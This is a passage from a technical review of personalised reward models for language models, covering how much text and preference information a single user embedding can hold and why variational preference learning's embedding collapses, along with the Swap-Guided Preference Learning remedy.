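*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) gives clearer numbers on the same point. The paper presents an autoencoder from Meta for sentences in 200 languages. The autoencoder starts from a translation model and averages the encoder's output into one vector of 1,024 numbers, which is all the decoder receives. The researchers kept this bottleneck, varied the training objective, and tested how well the model could repeat a sentence in its own language. They scored the copies with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and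 measures how many short word sequences two texts share. A model trained only to translate scored 28.6, and one also trained to copy scored 94.6. The researchers concluded that a fixed size "should not be seen as an hard limitation".

The better copies came with worse translation into English, which fell from 33.2 BLEU to 17.6. The researchers also tested whether the vector closest to a sentence's vector belonged to its translation, and the error rate rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. The vector could hold the wording, but storing it made sentences with the same meaning in different languages harder to match. For the final version, Duquenne and colleagues gave copying very little weight and added a term that pulls translations together. That version scores 32.4 on copying, or 41.7 after further training of the decoder alone. The encoder and its vectors did not change, so the extra nine points came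 from information in the vectors that the first decoder had not used.

A low score can also result from harmless paraphrase. In a sentence about a professor who "cautioned" that research was in its "early days", SONAR changed the quoted words to "warned" and "early stages" but kept his name, university and post. Other errors are more serious. The *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* tried SONAR on a paragraph explaining that a text can be embedded in French and decoded in English. The output was fluent but swapped the languages. A user's history contains many details that could be swapped like this, such as which of two things the user preferred. In the same test, an autoencoder based on the T5 model changed the name of one of the systems to "TomatoBox".

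### Recovering text from ordinary embeddings

Text embeddings are used to find passages with similar meanings, for example in search engines. They aren't trained to preserve the text, but they still contain much of it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov et al., 2023) recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word, each from a single embedding.

Their program, also called Vec2Text but unrelated to Google's, first guesses a text from the embedding. It then runs the guess through the same encoder, compares the result with the target embedding, and revises the text to bring the two closer. Reaching 92% took up to 50 rounds and a search over several candidate texts in each round. The first guess was never exactly right, although two-thirds of its words matched. As with cramming, the vector contained the information, but a single pass was not enough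 to extract it.

Longer passages were harder to recover exactly. With an OpenAI embedding model, the program recovered 61% of passages of up to 32 tokens exactly, but only 8% in a second test where passages averaged 81 tokens and could run to 128. It still got most of the words right in the longer passages, and it recovered 89% of patients' full names in clinical notes, so an embedding can keep a text's most sensitive details even when it loses the exact wording. Morris and colleagues did not test passages longer than 128 tokens.

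They also added random noise to the embeddings, which shows how precisely a decoder has to read them. With a small amount of noise, the BLEU score of the recovered text fell to 13% of its original value, while the quality of search results dropped by only about 2%. The exact wording seems to depend on tiny differences between vectors, and the general meaning on much larger ones. In the capacity formula, noise reduces B, the number of values the decoder can tell apart. A taste for short answers is probably closer to general meaning than to wording, so a user embedding might preserve it even if the user's sentences were unrecoverable. However, the recovery program was trained only on clean embeddings and might do better if trained on noisy ones.

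Decoders also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In an informal test described in the discussion of the *Literature Review*, SONAR's output began to break down only when the noise was about half the size of the vector.

Unlike crammed vectors, embeddings from trained encoders share a structure, even when the encoders differ. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method for translating one encoder's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both. For one pair of encoders, 99% of the translated vectors were closer to the right text's vector than to any other in a batch of about 8,000. Training on a lot of text can evidently produce a code that works for new texts, whereas searching for each text's vector separately did not.

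### Short and long histories

Whether a user's history fits in one vector depends first on its form. The short comments that PRISM participants wrote contain about 160 bits each, so Llama-3.1-8B's 4,866 bits would be enough for 30 of them. User embeddings are usually smaller. If a 512-number embedding also held 1.2 bits per number, it would hold about 600 bits, or four comments, which fill a fifth of a page. That is far below the five pages suggested by the embedding's raw size, though it is an extrapolation, since the smallest vector in the cramming experiments had 768 numbers.

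Preference pairs take up more space than comments. Ten pairs, each with a prompt and two 150-token responses, come to more than 3,000 tokens, about twice the most anyone has recovered from one vector. The full text of even a fairly short history of pairs is therefore already too long for one vector, but a few sentences in which users describe what they want can fit, at least when the encoder and decoder are good.

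A user with 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens each has a history of 100,000 tokens. At 3.7 bits per token, that is 370,000 bits, or 76 times Llama's measured capacity. It is also more than five times the 65,536 bits in the vector itself, so better training could not make most such histories fit, even with a perfect decoder.

Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. The encoder in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) produces one vector for every block of N tokens, so the representation grows with the text. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more codes to passages that are hard to predict and fewer to repetitive ones. Both designs give up the fixed size that makes a user embedding easy to store and process.

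A reward model may not need any of this extra space. If the user chose between two responses once in each of those 100 conversations, the choices add at most 100 bits to what the text already shows. Even Pythia-160M, the smallest Pythia model in the experiments, could decode nearly 400 bits from its vector. An embedding that also recorded how the responses differed could still leave out nearly all of the 100,000 tokens.

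## How many numbers a user's preferences require

How large the embedding must be depends on how many facts about the user affect the reward and on how the reward decoder uses the embedding. The simplest decoder multiplies each number in the embedding by a matching feature of the response and adds up the results, as in the example of Ana and Ben. Decoders of this kind have strict limits, but several predict choices well with a handful of numbers per user.

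### Which choices d numbers can express

Write w for the user's d numbers and φ(A) for the d features that the model computes from a response A and its prompt. The score is their inner product:

r(A | w) = w · φ(A) = w_1 φ_1(A) + … + w_d φ_d(A).

When the user compares A with B, only the difference δ = φ(A) − φ(B) matters. The model ranks A first if w · δ is positive and B first if it is negative. A short w can't produce all 2^n possible patterns of choices on n preference pairs.

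Suppose the two features are formality and warmth, and a user judges three pairs. Response A is more formal by one point in the first pair, warmer by one point in the second, and both in the third. If the model ranks A first in the first two pairs, both weights are positive, so it must also rank A first in the third. It can't represent a user who likes formality and warmth separately but finds the combination insincere. It also can't rank A second in the first two pairs and first in the third, so it can represent only six of the eight possible sets of judgments. A third feature that measures the combination would make all eight possible.

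In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for the general case. It assumes that the pairs are in general position, meaning that no difference vector is a combination of fewer than d of the others. The number of patterns that some w can produce is then

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

For ten pairs and d = 2, this gives 2 × (1 + 9) = 20 patterns out of 1,024. Each possible user is a point on a plane, with the two weights as coordinates. Each pair defines a line through the origin, and users on one side choose A while users on the other choose B. Ten lines cut the plane into 20 wedges, and everyone in a wedge makes the same ten choices. With five numbers the model can express 512 patterns, half of the total, and with ten numbers it can express all 1,024.

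In general, d numbers can fit any choices on d such pairs. A 512-number embedding could therefore fit any choices on 512 pairs, which is more than most users will judge.

Predicting new choices is harder than fitting past ones, however, and a short w has an advantage there. Suppose we add an eleventh pair to the ten. At d = 2, the new line passes through only two of the 20 wedges, so the first ten choices determine the eleventh for 18 of the 20 patterns. At d = 10, they determine it for only two of the 1,024 patterns. A model that can fit every pattern learns almost nothing about the next choice from the previous ones, unless training also makes some values of w more likely than others. Real choices are noisier than this count assumes, which worsens the problem for a long w.

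### Sign rank and the bound from retrieval

Cover's formula takes the features as given, but a reward model learns its features from data. If only a few patterns of choices occur among real users, training may find features that make those patterns possible with a short w. The length required then depends on the choices of the whole population. These can be written as a table with a row for each user and a column for each preference pair, containing 1 where the user chose the first response and −1 where they chose the second. The sign rank of the table is the smallest d for which each user and each pair can be given a vector of d numbers so that their dot products have the same signs as the table. A population that showed all 1,024 patterns on ten pairs would have a sign rank of 10. If users cared only about length, with some preferring longer answers and the rest shorter ones, the sign rank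 would be 1.

Search engines that use embeddings face a problem of the same form, with queries in place of users and documents in place of responses. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower limit on the dimension they need. In terms of users, suppose that each user likes k of n responses, that all vectors have length 1, and that the model must score every liked response above every other response by at least 2γ. If every possible set of k favorites belongs to some user, then

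(n choose k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

The proof is a volume argument. Two users with different favorites must have vectors at least 2γ apart for the model to score both sets of favorites correctly by the required amount. Balls of radius γ around the user vectors therefore don't overlap, and all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones.

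Taking logarithms shows that each number in the vector can contribute at most log₂(1 + 1/γ) bits. This matches the form of the capacity formula d × log₂ B, because the required gap between scores determines how many values the decoder can tell apart. At γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard in practice, the limit is about 3.5 bits per number. Picking out any two of 1,000 responses then takes at least six numbers, and any 100 of them at least 135.

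This result depends on the gap, because without it a construction from 1985 ranks the k favorites first using only 2k numbers, however many responses there are. For k = 1, 100 responses can be spaced evenly around a circle, with each user's vector pointing at their favorite. Two numbers are then enough, but the favorite scores 1 and its neighbors 0.998, so a small error in estimating the user can change the winner. The original version of the paper used an argument based on sign rank, which the researchers replaced with the gap argument because sign rank gives a weaker requirement.

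For reward models, the bound is mild. The proof works for any collection of distinct sets of favorites, so it applies to the actual number of users. If each of the world's eight billion people had a different set, telling them apart would take about 33 bits, and the bound would require only ten numbers. Ten might well be too few in practice. When Weller's group adjusted vectors directly to pick out every possible pair from 100 documents, they needed about 18 numbers, while the bound required only four. Still, the theorem gives no reason to think that 512 numbers are too few for human tastes.

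Weller's group also built LIMIT, a test that is superficially about preferences. Its documents are short profiles listing things that a person likes, and its queries take the form "who likes apples?" The small version has 46 profiles and 1,000 queries, each with two right answers, which together cover nearly every pair of profiles. The researchers solved this version with vectors of 12 numbers optimised directly for the test. Trained embedding models with up to 4,096 numbers placed fewer than 60% of the right profiles in their top two results. As with the crammed vectors, good vectors exist but the encoders don't produce them, and a lack of dimensions can't be the reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's large language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the 46 profiles in full.

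Cover's formula and the retrieval bound both depend on the score being an inner product, so neither applies to an arbitrary non-linear decoder. For example, if the 1,024 patterns of choices on the ten pairs are numbered from 0 to 1,023, a decoder that reads the binary digits of that number could predict all ten choices from an embedding with d = 1. The embedding is then limited only by how precisely the system stores the number and whether training can find such a decoder. This one would be very hard to learn, since going from 511 to 512 reverses all ten choices. The decoder in variational preference learning is a neural network that could in principle learn less extreme versions of this scheme, so the number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to what its embedding can express.

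### Reward models with a handful of numbers

Three reward models rely on the opposite assumption, that people's preferences differ in only a few ways.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of K prototypes. The user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so they amount to K − 1 free numbers. In one version of the model, each prototype is an ideal point in the space of responses, the user's own ideal point is a weighted average of these, and responses score higher the closer they are to it. In the other version, each prototype k has a function g_k that turns the prompt x into a vector, and the score is

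r(A | w) = f(A) · [w_1 g_1(x) + … + w_K g_K(x)],

where f turns the response into a vector. All users share f and the prototypes, and the system learns only the weights separately for each user.

The main test used a version of the Reddit post summary data in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. With K = 2, PAL predicted 92.8% of choices correctly for users seen in training and 91.6% for new users who had made ten choices each. A model without personalisation reached 58.9% and 55.4%. The personalised method of Li's group reached 91% for users seen in training but 55% for new ones. PAL needed only one free number per user because the users differed in only one way.

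Chen and colleagues also prove that, once there are enough users to learn the shared parts, the number of choices needed from each user grows with K rather than with the much larger dimension of the response vectors. However, if every prototype ranks A above B, then so does every mixture of them, and no choice of weights can represent a new user who prefers B. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for users outside the range of the learned prototypes.

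Shenfeld and colleagues use a plain inner product of J learned base functions and a user's weights, which can be negative. Their method, PReF, first applies singular value decomposition to the table of users' choices to find the few patterns that account for most of its variation. These patterns provide starting values for the weights and base functions, and training then adjusts both to fit the choices under the Bradley-Terry model. For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and the system estimates only the J weights. It selects each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights, and 15 such questions were as informative as more than 40 chosen at random.

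The researchers varied the number of base functions, J, on prompts from PRISM, using 40 choices per user to estimate the weights. Accuracy improved little beyond six functions. The singular values of the training data also levelled off at around six.

They compared PReF with other methods on the Attributes dataset, which has 84 simulated users. After 5, 10 and 20 choices from a new user, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%. Variational preference learning scored 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL scored between 56% and 61%. The paper's text describes these scores as a measure of how well each model predicts choices, but the caption calls them win rates. Using a short list of weights therefore did not lower the score in this comparison, except perhaps with the fewest choices, and PReF's score rose more than the others' as choices were added.

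Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, borrow their approach from systems that recommend films or products. Put every user's scores for every response in a matrix P with one row per user. If P has low rank B, it can be written as

P = W R,

where each row of W holds one user's B weights and R holds the scores that B base functions give to each response. There are far too many possible responses to list, so the researchers train a network to compute the B scores for any response. In their experiments this network is only a matrix applied to 4,096 features from an existing reward model. As in PAL, the weights can't be negative and add up to 1.

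The table shows the accuracy of LoRe for users who were absent from training, next to that of a single reward model for everyone.

| Data | Users | Choices per new user | Single model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | Simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | Simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Real annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
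| PRISM | Real participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The single model was also a linear function of the same 4,096 features, so LoRe's scoring for any one user was no more expressive. Its advantage should come from using different weights for different users. On the Reddit summaries, where the choices were the annotators' own, that advantage was only 2.4 points, even with 50 choices per user. The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four choices per user. PAL reached 59.0% on the new PRISM users.

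Even a short list of weights can be hard to estimate. Lee and colleagues note that a single value for each weight doesn't distinguish a user with consistent tastes from one whose choices are spread across several styles. Their encoder therefore also outputs an uncertainty estimate for the user, and training gives less influence to pairs on which the base functions disagree. *One Adapts to Any* addresses the scarcity of data by learning a common starting point for the weights, which should need only a few adjustments for a new user. Scarce data would be a good reason to keep the list short even if people's tastes were more complicated.

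### People or datasets

Much of the evidence that a user's preferences require only a few numbers comes from datasets whose makers built the users from a few components. The Reddit users in PAL's test differ only in whether they like long or short summaries, and Pets has only two types of user. Each simulated user in PersonalLLM is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so ten weights describe that user exactly. In Attributes, each user has two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as a preference for concise or verbose answers. When Shenfeld's group asked GPT-4 to name the dimensions that PReF had learned from Attributes, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resemble the attributes used to build the users. PReF works, but its success on such data doesn't show that so few numbers can describe real people's preferences.

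The result that six base functions suffice on PRISM also depends on simulated choices. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two judged the same responses, and PReF needs many users' choices on each pair. The researchers therefore had a language model play the participants and make about 50 judgements per prompt. A language model may exaggerate a few obvious traits and miss quirks a real person would show. The limit of 40 choices per user also matters, because a seventh base function can help only if there is enough data to estimate its weight.

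Real datasets can be too uniform for a different reason. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated images, PAL needed only a single prototype for all users to outperform earlier models. Chen's group suspect the cause is how such data are collected. Annotators often follow strict rubrics, and their choices then reflect the rubric more than their own taste. The Reddit summaries are among the datasets they criticise, and this uniformity may be why LoRe gained so little there.

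The best evidence from real people in these papers is a small study by Shenfeld's group. Each of 28 volunteers first compared 15 pairs of responses, which PReF used to estimate their weights. They then compared 15 more pairs, each containing GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to them. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The base functions came from the simulated users in Attributes, so even crude dimensions seem to carry over to real people. But the volunteers never compared their own version with one adapted to somebody else, so a change that nearly everyone liked could account for part of the result.

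In a 2026 study of choosing among ready-made responses, Fradkin, Si and Zervas used 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Their statistical model describes each user with 17 numbers: tastes for 13 style features, tastes for three attributes of the language model that wrote the answer, and a weight on accuracy. It estimates how much each taste varies across users, as a standard deviation on the same scale as Bradley-Terry scores. The standard deviation was 1.5 for links, 0.99 for emoji and 0.78 for tables, but only 0.01 for headers and 0.05 for a positive tone. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of users prefer one without.

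A handful of the 13 style features therefore account for most of the disagreement about style, which fits the idea that a few numbers can capture much of a user's preferences. Simulations showed that the method can underestimate small spreads, so the near-zero figures are less certain. The researchers chose the list of features themselves, so it can miss tastes they didn't think to measure. It appears to be incomplete, because even after allowing for style and accuracy, users differed considerably in how much they liked answers from reasoning models, which work through a problem before responding. Those answers must have had other qualities that some people liked more than others. The study also treats each vote as if it came from a different person, so it can't separate differences between people from changes in one person's mood or task.

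A typical user's choices also aren't enough to estimate seventeen numbers accurately. In a simulation where the system was given the right dimensions and the distribution of tastes across the population, learning from 40 choices per user provided 58% of the benefit of knowing the user's tastes exactly.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) did follow individuals on the same website. It ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users and compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. Such a large gap between two ways of summarising the same votes suggests that the individual rankings are noisy, so the lower figure probably overstates how much people disagree. A small set of features describing the topics and style of a user's prompts helped to predict that user's ranking.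 This again suggests that preferences have some simple structure, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions they have.

Other recent papers assume a low dimension. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) explicitly states this as an assumption of its model. *From Weights to Words* (2026) assumes that a few factors drive most everyday choices, and has a language model suggest reasons for people's choices and group those reasons into named dimensions. *P-GenRM* (2026) argues instead that open-ended conversation calls for a broader account of preferences than a limited set of fixed dimensions. To settle this question, researchers would need many real people to judge the same pairs of responses on a wide range of subjects. Shenfeld's group note that most available datasets lack this overlap.

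Even with such data, average accuracy could make preferences look simpler than they are. Capturing a preference that matters in one pair out of 100 can raise overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, because guessing is already right half the time. A researcher who added dimensions one at a time would see accuracy level off and might stop, even though 100 such preferences together could raise it from 50% to 100%. Six or even 17 numbers may be enough for tastes that affect nearly every answer, such as length and formatting, but they are much less likely to cover a user's preference for rabbits over birds, which matters only in conversations about pets.

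## Why a trained encoder can fail to keep what matters

In most tests of variational preference learning (VPL), the simulated users differ in a single respect, such as whether they value helpful or honest answers. An embedding needs only one or two bits to record that difference, so its size can't explain why VPL did no better than a single reward model in several of these tests. The cause must be how the encoder and decoder learn.

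### How VPL turns choices into an embedding

VPL's encoder reads precomputed vectors instead of the user's text. Poddar and colleagues run each prompt and response through a pretrained language model, either GPT-2 or the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, and keep only the vector from the last token. These vectors are then frozen. If a vector doesn't capture whether a response was honest, the encoder can't recover that information.

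Each preference pair is now two vectors, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. A small two-layer network, the pair encoder, merges them into one. An attention layer then takes the merged vectors for all the user's pairs, usually eight, relates them to each other, and combines them into a description of the user.

This description is a probability distribution. For each position j in the embedding, the encoder outputs a mean m_j and a standard deviation s_j, and the system draws z_j at random from the normal distribution they define. The larger s_j is, the further z_j tends to fall from m_j. This lets the encoder represent uncertainty about a user whose answers are few or contradictory. The embedding has 512 positions with GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama 2. The reward decoder, another small network, takes z concatenated with the vector of a new response and returns a score.

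Encoder and decoder learn together by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)) + β × KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair in which the user chose A. In the second, q(z | D) is the distribution that the encoder outputs for the user's data D, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at every position. (In some of their robot experiments the prior was learned too.) The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the first distribution is from the second:

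KL = ½ Σ (m_j² + s_j² − 1 − ln s_j²).

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, and the weight β determines how much it counts. It is meant to stop the encoder from memorising individual users, but the encoder can avoid it by giving every user these same values.

### Two datasets and a fixed questionnaire

For the Pets dataset, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. All the simulated users like birds most and rabbits least, but one group prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The two groups therefore agree on five of the six possible pairings, and a single reward model scored 94.9% on the full dataset. It scored 63.3% on the pairings of dogs with cats, which it could do by always predicting the larger group's preference. VPL scored 100% on both after seeing one to four of each user's choices between dogs and cats.

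UltraFeedback-P (UF-P) is harder. Each simulated user cares about one of the qualities that UltraFeedback rates, and chooses the response with the higher rating for it. In the version with two types of user, one type cares about helpfulness and the other about honesty. Poddar and colleagues kept only the roughly 4,000 pairs on which the two types disagree. In every pair, each response is chosen by one of the types, as with Ana and Ben, so a single reward model can't do better than chance. The version with four types adds one that cares about truthfulness and one that cares about instruction-following. Here the researchers removed the pairs on which all four types agree. They also removed each type's ties, where both responses have the same rating for the quality it cares about, which left about 7,500 pairs per type.

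With GPT-2, VPL reached 74.75% on two types, compared with 49.84% for a single reward model. On four types it reached 61.49%, compared with 53.48%. A single run with Llama 2 on two types gave 76.41%.

A reward model trained on only the honesty users' choices from the four-type data predicted 77.04% of them correctly, which gives a rough ceiling on accuracy. If the other types are about as predictable, VPL achieved a third of the possible gain on four types. On two types, its accuracy came close to 77%, so most of its remaining errors there probably came from misjudging the responses, not from misidentifying the user.

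Identifying the user was unusually easy, however. The pairs that the encoder sees come from a fixed pool of survey questions, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. In the two-type data, the types disagree on every question in the pool, so a single answer reveals the user's type. The encoder could succeed by memorising which answer to each question belongs to which type, without being able to recognise honesty in a response it had never seen. Memorised answers would be useless for a real user's history, which contains questions that no one else has answered. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest applying VPL to preferences that emerge naturally in conversation.

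The encoder tolerated mistakes in the answers. With a quarter of them reversed at test time, VPL still did better than a single reward model. With half reversed, the answers contain no information about the user, and VPL fell to the single model's level. This is good evidence that VPL's advantage came from the answers.

### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the tests of VPL with newer models and found that VPL's embedding often contained nothing about the user. They used Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters and an embedding of 1,024 numbers. In every full run with four types of user, the approximate posterior q(z | D) ended up with practically the same means and standard deviations for every user, a failure called posterior collapse.

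One test replaces z with random noise drawn from the prior and measures how much the predicted probability of the user's choice changes. With VPL, the change stayed negligible throughout training, so the embedding was not improving the decoder's predictions. The encoder's means varied early in training, but they soon drifted towards 0 and the standard deviations towards 1, the values at which the penalty is zero.

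A second test reverses all of a user's choices, which should make the encoder produce the embedding of someone with the opposite taste. On Pets, the three-billion-parameter model passed. Reversing the choices flipped the sign of the means (m_swap ≈ −m) and barely changed the standard deviations. With the eight-billion-parameter model, neither the means nor the standard deviations changed, so the encoder was producing the same embedding for users with opposite tastes. Yet VPL's accuracy with this model was 75%, compared with 61% for the single reward model. A completely collapsed embedding couldn't account for that difference, so the two results may have come from different runs.

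The swap test checks only the encoder. An embedding can pass it and still make no difference to the scores if the decoder hasn't learned to use it. Exchanging the embeddings of two real users would test the encoder and decoder together.

Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Preference data are noisy and hard to compress, which makes the embedding unreliable early in training. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, and it can predict many choices from these without information about the user. It therefore learns not to use the embedding.

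The way VPL joins the embedding to the response may add to the problem. Suppose the decoder were linear, with r(A | z) = a · φ(A) + b · z, where φ(A) is the response's vector. The user's contribution b · z would be the same for both responses and would cancel out in the difference:

r(A | z) − r(B | z) = a · (φ(A) − φ(B)).

The embedding z can affect the prediction only if the decoder learns to combine it with features of the response, for example by multiplying the two. VPL's decoder is non-linear and can learn to do this, but it can learn what everyone likes without z, which is probably easier.

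### An active embedding can still be useless

Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units, the positions in the embedding whose mean has a variance above 0.005 across the test data. They compared VPL with their own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), at three values of β. The table shows the results for the eight-billion-parameter model, with the share of active units in brackets.

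| β | VPL, two types | SPL, two types | VPL, four types | SPL, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 62.46% (0%) | 63.58% (92%) | 57.25% (0%) | 61.92% (94%) |
| 0.000003 | 62.66% (91%) | 63.71% (97%) | 57.14% (0%) | 62.21% (96%) |
| 0.00003 | 62.54% (91%) | 63.43% (90%) | 57.18% (0%) | 62.46% (86%) |

A single reward model was 62.59% accurate with two types of user and 57.40% accurate with four. With four types, VPL's embedding carried no information about the user, and VPL was no more accurate than the single model. SPL was about five percentage points more accurate.

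The two-type results show that preventing collapse isn't enough. At the lowest β, none of VPL's units were active. At the middle value, 91% were, but accuracy was only 0.2 points higher and still level with the single reward model's. With four types, the researchers gave the three-billion-parameter model only two to four pairs per user. About 31% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy again matched the single reward model's, at 56.92% against 56.94%.

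One reason is that the threshold for an active unit is very low. If the standard deviation of z_j is near 1 and its mean varies with a variance of 0.005, that position conveys at most ½ log₂(1.005) bits, or about 0.004. Hundreds of such positions could convey a few bits. But active units measure only how much the embedding varies, whatever the cause. Two users of the same type can receive different embeddings because they answered different survey questions. An encoder that recorded only which questions each user had answered could have many active units and still give the decoder no information about anyone's taste.

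A more informative check would be to train a simple classifier to predict the user's type from the embedding. If the classifier failed, the problem would probably be in the encoder. If it succeeded but the reward model's accuracy stayed at the level of a single model, the problem would probably be in the decoder.

### What the penalty charges for one bit

The KL penalty is an obvious suspect for collapse, because it is lowest when the embedding contains nothing. How much it charges for information follows from a short derivation. Let q(z) be the average of q(z | D) over all users. For any user,

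log [q(z | D) / p(z)] = log [q(z | D) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z)].

Averaging both sides over users and over the embeddings drawn for them gives

average KL = I(D; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the user's data and the embedding, and the second can't be negative. The average penalty, before multiplying by β, is therefore at least the information the embedding carries. VPL's loss uses natural logarithms, so one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693. An embedding that carries one bit about each user adds at least 0.693β to the average loss.

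At the three values of β in the table, this minimum penalty is about 0.0000002, 0.000002 and 0.00002. Poddar and colleagues used β = 0.0001 in their Pets experiment, which makes it 0.00007. They set β to 0 for UF-P, so their best-known results came from a model trained with no penalty on information.

An encoder that outputs normal distributions can come fairly close to the minimum. Suppose it records the user's type in one position, with a mean of 0.975 for one type and −0.975 for the other, and a variance of 0.05. The KL penalty is then about 1.5 nats (2.2 bits), and a decoder that used the sign of the sampled value z_j would confuse the types about once in 150,000 draws. Two such positions can identify any of four types for a penalty of about 3 nats, which adds 0.000009 to the loss at β = 0.000003.

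If each model's confidence matches its accuracy, raising accuracy from 57% to 62% lowers the prediction loss by about 0.02, more than 2,000 times the penalty. Even at the highest β in the table, the reduction is over 200 times the penalty.

This calculation depends on how β enters the loss. Both papers' algorithms multiply the KL by β once and add it to the prediction loss, but they don't specify whether to sum or average the KL over the samples in a batch. Summing the KL over a batch of 64 while averaging the prediction loss would make every penalty 64 times larger. At the highest β, identifying one of four types would then add about 0.006 to the loss, still less than the benefit of 0.02. Averaging the KL over the embedding's 1,024 positions would instead make the penalty smaller. Kim and Kim also vary the penalty's weight between 0 and 1 during training. If this weight multiplies β, it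 can only reduce the penalty.

The results also don't fit the explanation that the penalty on information is too high. On two types, VPL collapsed at the lowest β and stayed active when β was ten or a hundred times as large. In the robot simulations by Poddar and colleagues, β varied between 0 and 1, so a bit could add as much as 0.69 to the loss, but VPL still learned to tell users apart. In one simulation, 100 users ranked five places to put a bowl. Identifying one of the 120 possible rankings takes up to 6.9 bits, and VPL did much better than the methods without a user embedding.

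A better solution than an empty embedding therefore exists even with the penalty, but training seems to settle on the empty one. At first, the encoder's output is largely unrelated to the user's type, so the decoder improves fastest by learning from the responses. Once the decoder has stopped responding to z, changing the encoder no longer affects the predictions, so the prediction loss stops training the encoder. The penalty is then almost the only thing training it, and even a tiny penalty can push it towards the prior.

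The optimiser may make this worse. Both teams used AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of its recent size, so a small gradient that always points the same way can move a parameter about as fast as a large one. If the penalty supplies the only consistent gradient, even a very low β may not prevent collapse.

A very low β also does little to keep irrelevant information out. The information in the embedding splits into two parts:

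I(D; z) = I(type; z) + I(D; z | type).

The second part covers everything that doesn't depend on the user's type, such as which survey questions the user answered. The penalty weights both parts equally, and at these values of β it is very small for both. This could explain how VPL's embedding became active on two types without becoming useful.

### Three changes to the model

SPL changes the training loss, the encoder and the decoder. The change to the loss builds on the swap test. During training, the encoder processes each user's pairs twice, once as they are and once with the choices reversed. An extra term in the loss pushes the two mean vectors to point in opposite directions and the two sets of standard deviations to stay alike:

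guidance loss = ½ (1 + cos(m, m_swap)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ℓ is the logarithm of the variances, and η is a weight set to 0.1. If the means depended only on which questions the user had answered, reversing the choices wouldn't change the means, and the first part of this loss would be at its maximum. The reversed user needn't resemble a real one. For example, reversing the choices of someone who values honesty would produce a user who prefers dishonest answers.

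The change to the encoder replaces the normal distribution with a more flexible one. The system still draws a starting vector z_0 from a normal distribution, but then transforms it in two steps, each of which shifts and rescales every number depending on the numbers before it. This is an inverse autoregressive flow, an established technique that can produce skewed distributions and others with several peaks. Kim and Kim control it with an extra vector c from the encoder, which they also compute for the reversed choices and split into two parts:

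c_d = ½ (c − c_swap) and c_s = ½ (c + c_swap).

Any part of c that depends only on the text of the questions is the same in c_swap, so it cancels in c_d, leaving only parts that depend on the user's choices. The flow uses c_d to set the shifts and c_s to set the scales, so information about the user's choices has a separate route into the embedding.

SPL's decoder uses z to compute a multiplier and an offset for each number in the response's vector, instead of joining z to that vector as VPL's decoder does. This lets it weight the same feature of a response differently for each user, which VPL's decoder has to learn to do from scratch.

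Kim and Kim tested combinations of these changes on four types with the eight-billion-parameter model.

| Changes to VPL | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance loss only | 57.18% | 0% |
| New decoder only | 56.95% | 0% |
| Guidance loss and new decoder | 56.87% | 0% |
| Flow only | 59.10% | 11% |
| Flow and new decoder | 62.08% | 93% |
| Flow and guidance loss | 62.14% | 94% |
| All three | 62.21% | 96% |

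The flow was essential, but it worked well only with at least one of the other two changes, and adding either worked about as well as adding both. The new decoder failed on its own, so VPL's way of joining z to the response can't be the whole cause of collapse.

Replacing SPL's flow with a standard one, which receives c without the split, lowered accuracy to 60.56%. The standard flow can represent equally complicated distributions, so this result supports separating the user's choices from the questions.

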